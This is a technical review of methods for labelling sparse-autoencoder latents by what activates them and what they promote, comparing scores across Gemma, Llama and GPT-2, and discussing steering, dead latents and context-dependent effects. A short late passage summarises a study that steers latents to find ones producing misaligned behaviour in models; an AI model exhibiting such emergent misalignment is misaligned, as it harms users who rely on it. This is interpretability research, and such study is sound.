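It is not entirely clear which model did the judging. The January 2025 version names Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the version published that July names GPT-4o mini, but both report the same output scores of 49.2, 56.5 and 54.9 for the three basic methods on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream.

### The results by model

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first and the output test second. Both ensembles in the table combine all three methods. The figures are averages over all layers, with 95% margins of 1.3 to 2.9 points.

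| Units described | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw ensemble | Concatenated ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream SAEs | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, feed-forward SAEs | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream SAEs | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
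| Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward SAEs | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream SAEs | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward SAEs | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

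MaxAct beats both output-centric methods on the input test for every model and type of unit, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues report. They also write that the reverse holds on the output test, often by margins of up to 15 to 30 points, but this is wrong. On that test, VocabProj scores below MaxAct in three of the seven rows, and on Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream it is 7.6 points behind, well outside the margins of error. The large gaps are all on the input test, and neither output-centric method leads MaxAct by more than 8.9 points on the output test.

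TokenChange is more reliable than VocabProj. It beats MaxAct on the output test in six rows, though by only 0.2 points in one. VocabProj's output scores improve with layer depth, as expected from the lens.

The scores look better than they are because a judge who learns nothing from a description still picks the right set a third of the time. If a fraction $q$ of the descriptions identify the right set and the judge guesses on the rest, the score is

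$$s = q + \frac{1-q}{3} \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{3s - 1}{2}$$

For Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, this gives about 24% for MaxAct, 35% for VocabProj, 32% for TokenChange and 50% for the concatenated ensemble. For its feed-forward SAEs, MaxAct gets only 3%, which can't be distinguished from guessing. So the output-centric labels are better on this model, but on their own they still fail for about two thirds of latents. (This assumes that a bad description never misleads the judge. If it sometimes does, the true fractions are a little higher.)

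Oddly, only 30% of the MaxAct descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream pass the input test, yet 72% pass the output test, the best MaxAct output score in the table. Perhaps the descriptions are accurate but the latents are hard to activate. The paper describes these SAEs as TopK SAEs, in which a latent that activates on one text can stay inactive on a paraphrase. Whatever the reason, MaxAct labels for these latents are a better guide to what clamping does than the Gemma results suggest.

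The output test is also much easier than steering. The judge only has to tell the latent's text from that of two random latents, and is told to judge content and ignore quality, so repetitive text can pass. If a latent makes the model write "school school school", the label "primary education" would probably pass, because neither of the other two sets of text is likely to be about schools.

### Where the gain from ensembles comes from

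No ensemble is best on both tests. The raw ensemble of all three methods is the safest choice, since it beats MaxAct on the input test in every row and on the output test in all but one. The concatenated ensemble usually has a higher output score but a lower input score, sometimes far lower. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the format of the descriptions explains this, because a long description gives the sentence writer more information, while a concise one is easier for the judge to match.

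They argue that ensembles do well because a full description needs both the input side and the output side. The smaller ensembles give a more complicated picture. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream:

| Evidence given to the explainer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct alone | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| VocabProj alone | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange alone | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| MaxAct and VocabProj | 66.9 | 52.0 |
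| MaxAct and TokenChange | 67.0 | 61.9 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange | 53.1 | 63.0 |
| All three | 66.6 | 64.9 |

Adding activating texts to the lens tokens (VocabProj) lowers the output score from 56.5 to 52.0. Adding TokenChange tokens instead raises it to 63.0, and using all three adds less than two more points. So on this model, most of the improvement in describing outputs comes from combining two kinds of evidence about outputs. For someone who wants labels only for steering, VocabProj and TokenChange together are nearly as good as all three.

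The score on the input test improves by about ten points whichever output list the explainer sees alongside the activating texts. Some of this improvement may come from the prompt rather than the listed tokens. MaxAct labels are typically short phrases, whereas the prompt for the raw ensembles specifies one or two sentences on what triggers the latent and what it does. The sentence writer is told to include words from the description, so a longer description gives the latent more chances to activate. MaxAct descriptions written with the longer prompt would have been a useful control. Gur-Arieh and colleagues regenerated MaxAct labels for 1,080 latents, but in the usual format, and these scored about the same as Neuronpedia's.

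They acknowledge that the output-centric methods and the ensembles are sensitive to the prompt, and that the output test is fairly noisy. Latent 1450 at layer 19, from a feed-forward SAE, shows how a prompt can mislead the explainer. Its TokenChange description refers to the term "general", but from the lens tokens the explainer produced an account of self-reflection, purpose and the exploration of identity in literature or philosophy. A prompt that asks for a cohesive theme invites this kind of answer when the tokens have no such theme.

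Human ratings broadly agreed with the automated tests. Six graduate students, rating descriptions of 100 Gemma-2-2B latents, put MaxAct above VocabProj on inputs, VocabProj above MaxAct on outputs, and the raw ensemble highest on both. VocabProj did somewhat worse on outputs than the automated test suggested. In a separate check, three students did the same task as the judge for 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the judge outperformed the students, but a judge can pass this test while doing slightly worse than a person, so the result doesn't establish that it outperformed them.

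### How often the two descriptions agree

To see how the descriptions differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents from Gemma Scope by hand. Half came from residual stream SAEs and half from feed-forward SAEs. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example: MaxAct description, then VocabProj description |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, particularly horror, drama and fantasy; the same, with an emphasis on suspense |
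| Composition, where the two describe different aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones; days, weeks and months |
| Abstraction, where the promoted tokens are broader | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different, with no clear relation | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection and identity |

The boundaries between groups are a matter of judgement. Birdwatching, for instance, seems narrower than birds and wildlife rather than broader. But the distinction matters for steering, because a user who clamps the bird latent based on its MaxAct label will get text about birds, while one who clamps the political latent will get "week" and "day". If the abstraction group is mostly like the bird latent, about 64% of the activation labels would be good enough to steer with, and 36% would mislead users.

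This result is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' finding that the two meanings differ for 70.7% of latents, but some of the gap comes from how a difference is defined. Counting everything except "similar" as a difference gives 59% here. The sample is also more favorable than a random one, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only descriptions that passed both tests, which leaves latents with vague effects underrepresented.

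### What the descriptions cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues recommend the output-centric methods partly because they need less compute. They estimate that describing every feed-forward unit in Gemma-2-2B takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations with MaxAct, $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ with VocabProj and $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ with TokenChange. The MaxAct and VocabProj figures are consistent with their method, but the TokenChange figure is far too low.

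MaxAct runs the model on a text sample once, and this single run provides activations for every unit. A sample like Neuronpedia's has 25,000 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. TokenChange needs a separate clamped run of 1,024 tokens for each unit. The two therefore process the same number of tokens at

$$\frac{3{,}200{,}000}{1{,}024} = 3{,}125$$

units. Beyond that, TokenChange is more expensive, and a single Gemma Scope SAE has at least 16,384 latents. By the paper's own rule for counting operations, $9.9 \times 10^{13}$ pays for about 8,000 tokens, or eight clamped runs. Gemma-2-2B has roughly 240,000 feed-forward neurons.

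TokenChange still needs much less compute than MaxAct to describe a handful of latents, which is often all that a user needs before steering. VocabProj, which never runs the model, needs about 140 times less compute than MaxAct for all the units. These estimates exclude the explainer, which writes a description for each latent in every method.

### Reviving "dead" latents

Researchers usually call a latent dead if it is never active on the sampled text. Dead latents make up as much as 29% of some Gemma-2 SAEs, and MaxAct can't describe them. VocabProj and TokenChange don't need activating text, so they can describe dead latents too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used the results to look for inputs that would activate these latents.

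The test covered 1,850 latents from Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, with about 1,600 prompts for each. Gemini wrote 150 of these prompts as sentences based on the latent's descriptions. The other 1,450 consisted of the special token that marks the start of a text, followed by tokens from the latent's VocabProj and TokenChange lists, either alone or in random combinations of up to 32. A latent counted as revived if any prompt activated it.

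This revived 491 residual stream latents, which they report as 62%, and 85 feed-forward latents, or 9.1%. They describe the sample as evenly split between the two types, but in that case 491 would be 53%. Of the 576 revived latents, 423 were active on a prompt of the start token and one other token, and Gemini's sentences account for only 70.

The simplest explanation for most of the revivals is that these latents track rare tokens. In a sample of 3.2 million tokens, each token in Gemma-2's vocabulary would appear 12.5 times on average, but common words take up most of the sample, so many rare tokens would never appear. A latent that responds to one of these would look dead, but putting its token in a prompt would activate it. This supports the view that whether a latent is dead depends partly on the text researchers used.

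The experiment is weaker evidence that the descriptions are right. A single token after the start token is an unusual input because the model has no other context, so a latent that is active there may not be active on the same word in an ordinary sentence. The experiment also has no control. With 1,600 tries, some latents might have been active on tokens from another latent's lists. The 70 revivals from written sentences are the best evidence for the descriptions because those sentences were based on what the latents were supposed to mean.

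One of them is latent 64628 at layer 23, from a residual stream SAE. Its VocabProj description is gaming, with a focus on players and game mechanics. A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and clamping it made the model write about games being poorly balanced, an evening of bowling and a FIFA title. The description fits both the input and the output. Only the output matters for steering, so a user could have clamped this latent successfully even if no text had activated it.

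### Labels that mix activations and lens tokens

Neuronpedia now offers explanation methods that use both the inputs that activate a latent and the tokens it promotes. *np_token-act-pair-logits* is a version of the original OpenAI method that, since May 2025, also gives the explainer model the tokens with the highest lens scores. *np_max-act-logits* gives the explainer model the most strongly activating token in each example, the 24 tokens around it and the latent's top ten lens tokens. This second method is in effect a raw ensemble of MaxAct and VocabProj, although Neuronpedia presents it as an attempt to replicate the labelling in Anthropic's work on attribution graphs.

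Neuronpedia announced the second method on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, as a concise "Say _" method. A label such as "say Austin" is useful for steering because it makes clear that the word is an output. But a short label can also leave this unclear. Neuronpedia gives latent 105047 in an SAE for layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the label "max", which could mean that the latent detects the word, promotes it or both. Neuronpedia labels may also no longer come only from activating texts, so a study that compares labels with effects should check which explainer produced them.

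Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that, for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, this combination of activating texts and lens tokens was the weakest of the ensembles on the output test. That may not hold for Neuronpedia's version, which uses a different prompt and fewer lens tokens. Still, there is little evidence that adding lens tokens to activating texts makes a label much better at predicting what clamping will do.

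Several later methods work only on the input side. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent to propose, test and refine explanations, but it defines a correct explanation as one that describes what activates the latent. In the MaxAct+VocabProj baseline from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), the prompt covers only what causes a neuron's activations, and the vocabulary tokens come from the neuron's input weight vectors.

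### Models that explain their own latents

Another group of methods gives a latent's direction to a language model and trains the model to put it into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, did this with three sizes of Gemma 3. They add a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

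Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the residual vectors at the modified positions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is much like steering, except that the model has been trained to describe the direction. Meng and colleagues note that models without this training can sometimes name a concept added in this way, but not reliably, so they fine-tune the layers after the injection on 12,000 to 48,000 pairs of latents and explanations. The trained model can explain new latents without any activating texts.

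Since the method sees only the decoder direction, one might expect its explanations to be output-centric. But the training explanations come from Neuronpedia's activating texts, and the score is the share of new latents for which a judge finds that the generated explanation agrees with Neuronpedia's. The method therefore learns to predict what activates a latent from the direction the latent adds. These are the scores after training on 12,000 pairs, with the layer in brackets:

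| Model | About a quarter of the way through | About halfway | About two thirds | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 19.6% (7) | 18.7% (13) | 8.9% (17) | 3.9% (22) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.9% (9) | 29.4% (17) | 21.9% (22) | 11.2% (29) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.1% (16) | 39.4% (31) | 40.3% (40) | 24.5% (53) |

Agreement is lowest in layers near the end of all three models. This would be expected if the decoder directions of early latents mostly reflect the model's input and those of late latents mostly reflect its upcoming output. But injecting a direction late also leaves the model fewer layers to turn it into an explanation, and the scores can't separate the two causes. Some of the late-layer explanations counted as wrong might even be good descriptions of what the latent promotes. Running them through the output test would show whether they are.

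Other work of this kind has the same bias toward inputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) takes its training explanations for Llama-3.1-8B latents from Neuronpedia. *SAEExplainer* (2026) also starts from a latent's direction, but trains its explainer toward explanations that score well on the SAE's activations. These methods use the decoder direction, but their standard for a good explanation is still the one used in MaxAct.

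### Effects that depend on the context

TokenChange averages over random text, which can hide an effect that occurs only in some contexts. Suppose clamping a latent raises the logit of "war" by 6 in passages about competition and has no effect on it elsewhere. If 5% of positions are in such passages, the average rise is 0.3. A token that rises by 0.5 everywhere would rank higher, although it has less to do with what the latent does when it is active.

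Liu and colleagues avoid this by intervening only on text where the latent is already active. They treat lens tokens as a first guess at the output because they consider VocabProj too unstable across layers to be the ground truth. They find their method most informative in the middle layers, where neither the activating texts nor the lens reliably describes the effect.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the description is for. Studying a latent where it is active makes sense for understanding what it does in normal use. But a user who steers usually clamps a latent in text where it would have been inactive, such as a poem that has nothing to do with hair, and TokenChange's random passages are probably closer to that situation.

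The choice matters little if a latent has the same effect everywhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes testing for this by intervening on a latent in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes. It sorts latents into three groups: those with a reusable effect, those whose effects vary in a few systematic ways, and those whose effects have no simple structure. An average over passages can be expected to describe what clamping will do on a new prompt only for latents in the first group.

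## Can a list of promoted tokens capture what a latent does?

The output score and most output-centric labels describe a latent's effect by the tokens it promotes. A list of tokens can fully describe that effect only if the effect appears in the next token and is much the same at every steering strength, in every prompt and alongside other latents. None of these conditions holds in general, although some of the evidence against them is weaker than it looks.

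### One latent at several strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with latent 26221 at layer 20. They had labeled it "AI self-disclaimer" because its top activating texts typically open with "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They asked the model eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and sampled 12 answers to each at every steering strength. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and at least 60% of its words are distinct.

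| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Turning up a disclaimer latent made disclaimers rarer, when it should have made them more common or at least no rarer. At +500, the model wrote in a contemplative voice ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). But only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and none were at +1,000, so the complete absence of disclaimers there mostly reflects broken text.

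The original label may also be wrong. Two language-model labellers, given only the latent's top activating texts, both described it as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description would make the result less surprising, because strengthening the latent would add introspection, which would displace the disclaimers until the text became incoherent.

The case is cleaner in Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-tuned version, where latent 3997 at layer 20 has a similar label. At a coefficient of −200, all 36 answers used a collective "we" voice, compared with two at baseline, and 89% were intact. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so many answers had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer. At +100 and +200, neither measure changed. A user who only turned this latent up moderately would conclude that it does nothing. A token list could easily include "we" and "our", but it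 would also need to include the strengths and direction at which they apply.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents for similar switches. Their rule flagged one, but its steered text was fragments separated by commas. The rule could not have found the disclaimer latent, because it required a latent's typical words to become rarer and the text to stay fairly predictable to the unsteered model. A second search ranked steered texts by how far their vocabulary had shifted, and the disclaimer latent at +500 came second. Automated reviewers rejected all of the top ten as degenerate, apparently including that one. The authors rightly give no estimate of how common such switches are, since the evidence for strength dependence is essentially one clean case.

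### Several latents at once

Arad and colleagues steer only one latent at a time, which they list as a limitation, and they leave open how latents interact. In the first-order approximation there are no interactions, because the effect of pushing along several decoder directions is the sum of the separate effects. This approximation can fail at the strengths people use for steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen latents labeled philosophy of mind, self-disclaimer and wonder. The model could still write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre when they suppressed any one of them at −500. When they suppressed all three, it produced a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with made-up codes instead of content.

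Three directions together also make a longer push, in this case about 1.9 times as long, so the fair comparison is with other pushes of similar length:

| Push | Texts with made-up codes |
|---|---|
| All three latents at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy latent alone at −1,000 | 1 of 90 |
| 50 random directions at −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents at −500 | 0 of 360 |

This failure seems specific to these three latents, although the difference between seven texts and one is not conclusive. The other sets of three also damaged texts, making between 8% and 54% of them degenerate by a simple test for repeated words and very short outputs, compared with 4% for the original set.

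The results for other models are weaker. On Gemma-2-2B-it, raising three latents at +200 each made 58% of the texts for unrelated tasks degenerate, while raising one of them at +200 made none degenerate. But the combined push from three latents has a length of 345, and raising the single latent at +400 made 39% degenerate. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 19, suppressing three latents made 5 of 24 texts degenerate, and suppressing one by an equal length made 3 of 24 degenerate. Much of the apparent interaction between latents is therefore due to the larger combined push.

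One latent can also mask another's effect. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) removes a latent at one layer and measures how the latents at the next layer change. According to the paper, if a "sibling" latent also activates the same later latent, removing only one of the two will appear to have no effect. The output score is less prone to this problem because it adds a direction instead of removing one.

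### The same latent in different prompts

The output score comes from a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,". The most direct evidence on how much the prompt matters is in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, which studies three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In each context where a latent is active, the method runs the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction twice, with and without that latent. The difference in logits, $\Delta$, is the latent's effect in that context. Over $n$ contexts, the consistency of the effect is the average cosine between pairs:

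$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

Suppose removing a latent lowers only the logit of "France" in two contexts and only that of "Japan" in two others. Two of the six pairs of contexts have a cosine of 1 and the other four have 0, so $C$ is 1/3. A token list averaged over the four contexts would contain both countries but wouldn't show which one to expect in a new prompt.

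Few latents had effects that pointed in one direction. Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in more often had effects that varied within a few directions, and latents for copying and rule-following mostly had effects with no simple structure. In one copying task, for example, the model reads a string of random words, then sees part of it again and has to supply the word that came next the first time, so a latent that helps with this should promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in the next.

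The model relies on these latents in a task where the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words. Removing nine of them from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A good description of a copying latent's effect would be "copy what came next last time," which no fixed list of tokens could express.

The measure is stricter than a user needs. It compares changes in all the logits, most of which belong to tokens the model would never write in that context. It also ignores the size of each effect, so a negligible change counts as much as a large one. A latent could reliably make "hair" the most likely token and still have a low $C$. Removing a latent where it is active also differs from clamping it where it is inactive.

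Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, come closer to ordinary steering. They gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT different roles to play, each with a name, job and personality type, and asked yes-or-no questions about values such as resilience. They then multiplied one latent's activation by 100 on the words "your values" in the prompt, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 25 of Llama. The same latent could strengthen a value for some roles, weaken it for others and leave it unchanged for the rest. Most changes went in one direction, though, and the ratio of changes in the rarer direction to changes in the more common one averaged between 0.02 and 0.19, depending on the value.

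They also found that the shares of roles strengthened, weakened and unchanged were similar for new roles and questions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. That is weaker evidence than it seems. If a latent strengthens a value for 10% of the first roles, weakens it for 10% of the new ones, and leaves the other 90% unchanged both times, the cosine is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.99$$

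even though the effect has completely reversed.

A latent's effect can also be strong on some prompts and missing on others. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) steered gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with a latent at layer 11. Steering with this latent added at least three of the words that mark the target behaviour on 10 of 33 prompts, and steering with a set of five latents did so on 16. The rival method that the paper promotes succeeded on 23. The paper used one steering strength for every prompt, so the steering may have been too weak in some of the failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors built from contrasting examples, without SAEs, also vary widely in effect from one sample to the next and sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect.

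A user who knows which prompts matter can avoid much of this uncertainty by computing the gradient on those prompts instead of relying on a score from one neutral prompt. Guo and colleagues used the gradient on each prompt to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. Across their four models, the prediction was correct for 91% to 97% of the removals that had any effect. The gradient may be a worse guide for edits of other sizes.

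### Measuring effects on the text

Latents in middle layers tend to have low input and output scores, yet experimenters often steer there. One explanation is that their effects take more than one token to appear, or appear as a kind of content rather than as particular words. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measure such effects with the SAE itself, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

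1. Add a steering vector at layer 12 and have the model write 896 texts of 32 tokens. Do the same without steering.
2. Run all the texts back through the model as far as layer 12, and record the activations of the SAE's 16,384 latents.
3. Average each latent's activation over the steered texts, and subtract its average over the unsteered ones.

With $f$ for the SAE's encoder, the effect is

$$y = \mathbb{E}_{steered}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{unsteered}[f(x)]$$

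This differs from tracing a push through later layers, as they point out. The latents that measure the effect are at the same layer as the push, and they activate on the text the model wrote. Labels from activating texts work well here, since the only question is what the text contains.

Latent 12904 is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with it, the model wrote years, and the latents that became more active included ones for the last digit of a year and for a space before a number. A list of promoted tokens might show only a space and some digits, which would be much harder to interpret. A latent that is active on "say" similarly raised one for "hello" and one for opening quotation marks. Both look like the "primary" latent that made the model write "school". (Chalnev and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the month example.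 A latent for weddings mostly raised itself and other latents for weddings.)

The method is itself noisy. For the month latent, the largest change by far was in a latent that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. The method also requires generating about 29,000 tokens per latent, or 470 million for the whole SAE, whereas the output score is computed from one next-token distribution.

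Chalnev and colleagues then used these measurements to find better steering vectors. They measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE at the same layer and fitted a linear map from vectors to effects, $\hat{y} = xM + b$. To steer toward the concept of latent $j$, their method, SAE-TS, uses

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

scaled to length one. The column $M_j$ is the direction that the map predicts will most increase latent $j$ in the text the model writes. The other term removes side effects common to most steering vectors. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the texts covered the topic and how coherent they were, each between 0 and 1, and the final score is the product. The table gives the best score at any strength on Gemma-2-2B.

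| Topic | The latent's own direction | Contrastive activation addition | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
| French | 0.059 | 0.268 | 0.319 |
| Christianity | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 |
| Weddings | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 |
| Average of nine topics | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |

One latent detects London, but steering with its decoder direction hardly ever made the model mention the city, even at high strengths. A different direction at the same layer worked well. So when a middle-layer latent has the right label but a low output score, another direction in that layer may still be suitable for steering.

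SAE-TS had a smaller advantage on Gemma-2-9B, where it averaged 0.338 and contrastive activation addition averaged 0.253, though contrastive activation addition did better on four topics. On the smaller model, results were similar with a second opening, "Surprisingly,". SAE-TS can only target concepts that have a latent in the SAE.

### Behaviours that no short list names

Some of a latent's effects aren't tied to particular words. In the questionnaire Kang and colleagues used, a model that values achievement should answer "yes" to "Should I continue until everything is perfect?" and "no" to "Should I hang around doing nothing?" A latent that strengthened this value would promote "yes" after the first question and "no" after the second, so averaging its effect on tokens over both questions would show neither word being promoted.

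Refusals tend to open with stock phrases, so a token list could pick up a refusal latent if the test prompt were a request. But after "In my experience," there is nothing to refuse, and those phrases no longer fit the sentence. Tone is harder to capture this way because it consists of many small choices over a whole passage.

Other latents promote different words in each text, such as the pairs of latents Sun and colleagues found that track the text's topic. In *Breaking the Block* (2025), a latent tied to the marker that opens the user's turn made answers more relevant at moderate steering strengths and worse at high ones. A reader would not expect this effect from a list of formatting tokens, though the evidence comes from a few case studies.

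To find latents for behaviours like these, researchers have to read or grade whole texts. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did this for misaligned behaviour:

1. Take the 1,000 latents whose activations differ most between the conditions being compared.
2. Steer with each at one moderate strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most of the behaviour.
3. Steer with those 40 at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical scale of activations at that layer.
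4. For each latent, use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the output is incoherent, and grade the text for misalignment.

This comes to 1,600 combinations of latent and strength, each of which needs generated answers and a grader. That is feasible for one behaviour, but not for labelling every latent in an SAE. Step 2 could also miss a latent that needs a different strength.

For some latents, a token list is exactly right. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one in the last layer of a two-layer model that activates when "board" should come next because of a pattern earlier in the text. Its decoder direction promotes "board" above every other token, and experiments that removed the latent supported this reading. When the latent activates depends heavily on context, but its output is always the same word, and there are no later layers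 to change it.

### Token scores as a first filter

Defenders of the output score can accept most of this, because the full test after the filter can cover several steering strengths and the user's own prompts. The user wastes one test if the filter wrongly passes a latent, and if it wrongly rejects one, another latent may have the same effect.

That last point depends on how many candidates there are and why the filter fails. Suppose it rejects half of the latents that would work. The user's chance of ending up with none is 50% if there is one suitable latent, but about 3% if there are five and the filter's errors are independent. The errors may be nearly independent for a concept like hair, but for tone or copying the filter would tend to reject all five for the same reason, so having more candidates would hardly help.

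Some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. Scoring a latent on one neutral prompt takes six seconds, so scoring it on 20 relevant prompts instead would take two minutes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also drops the token list. Its filter adds up the absolute changes in probability over all tokens, averages the total over held-out prompts, and discards latents below 0.01, which corresponds to moving half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others. Like ΔToken Confidence, this shows that a latent affects the output but not which tokens it promotes.

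Even this kind of measure depends on the strengths tested. In the same paper, 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9B model failed to respond within the range of strengths tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. A fixed range may be too weak in late layers, where residual vectors are usually longer. This could explain why the result seems to contradict the higher output scores in late layers, since Arad and colleagues scale each push to the activations on the prompt.

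The defence works less well for labels. A user who filters latents by output score still sees what a latent does before relying on it, but people often rely on a label such as "promotes words about hair" instead of testing the latent. To be safe to use this way, the label would have to include the steering strength and the kind of prompt for which someone checked it.
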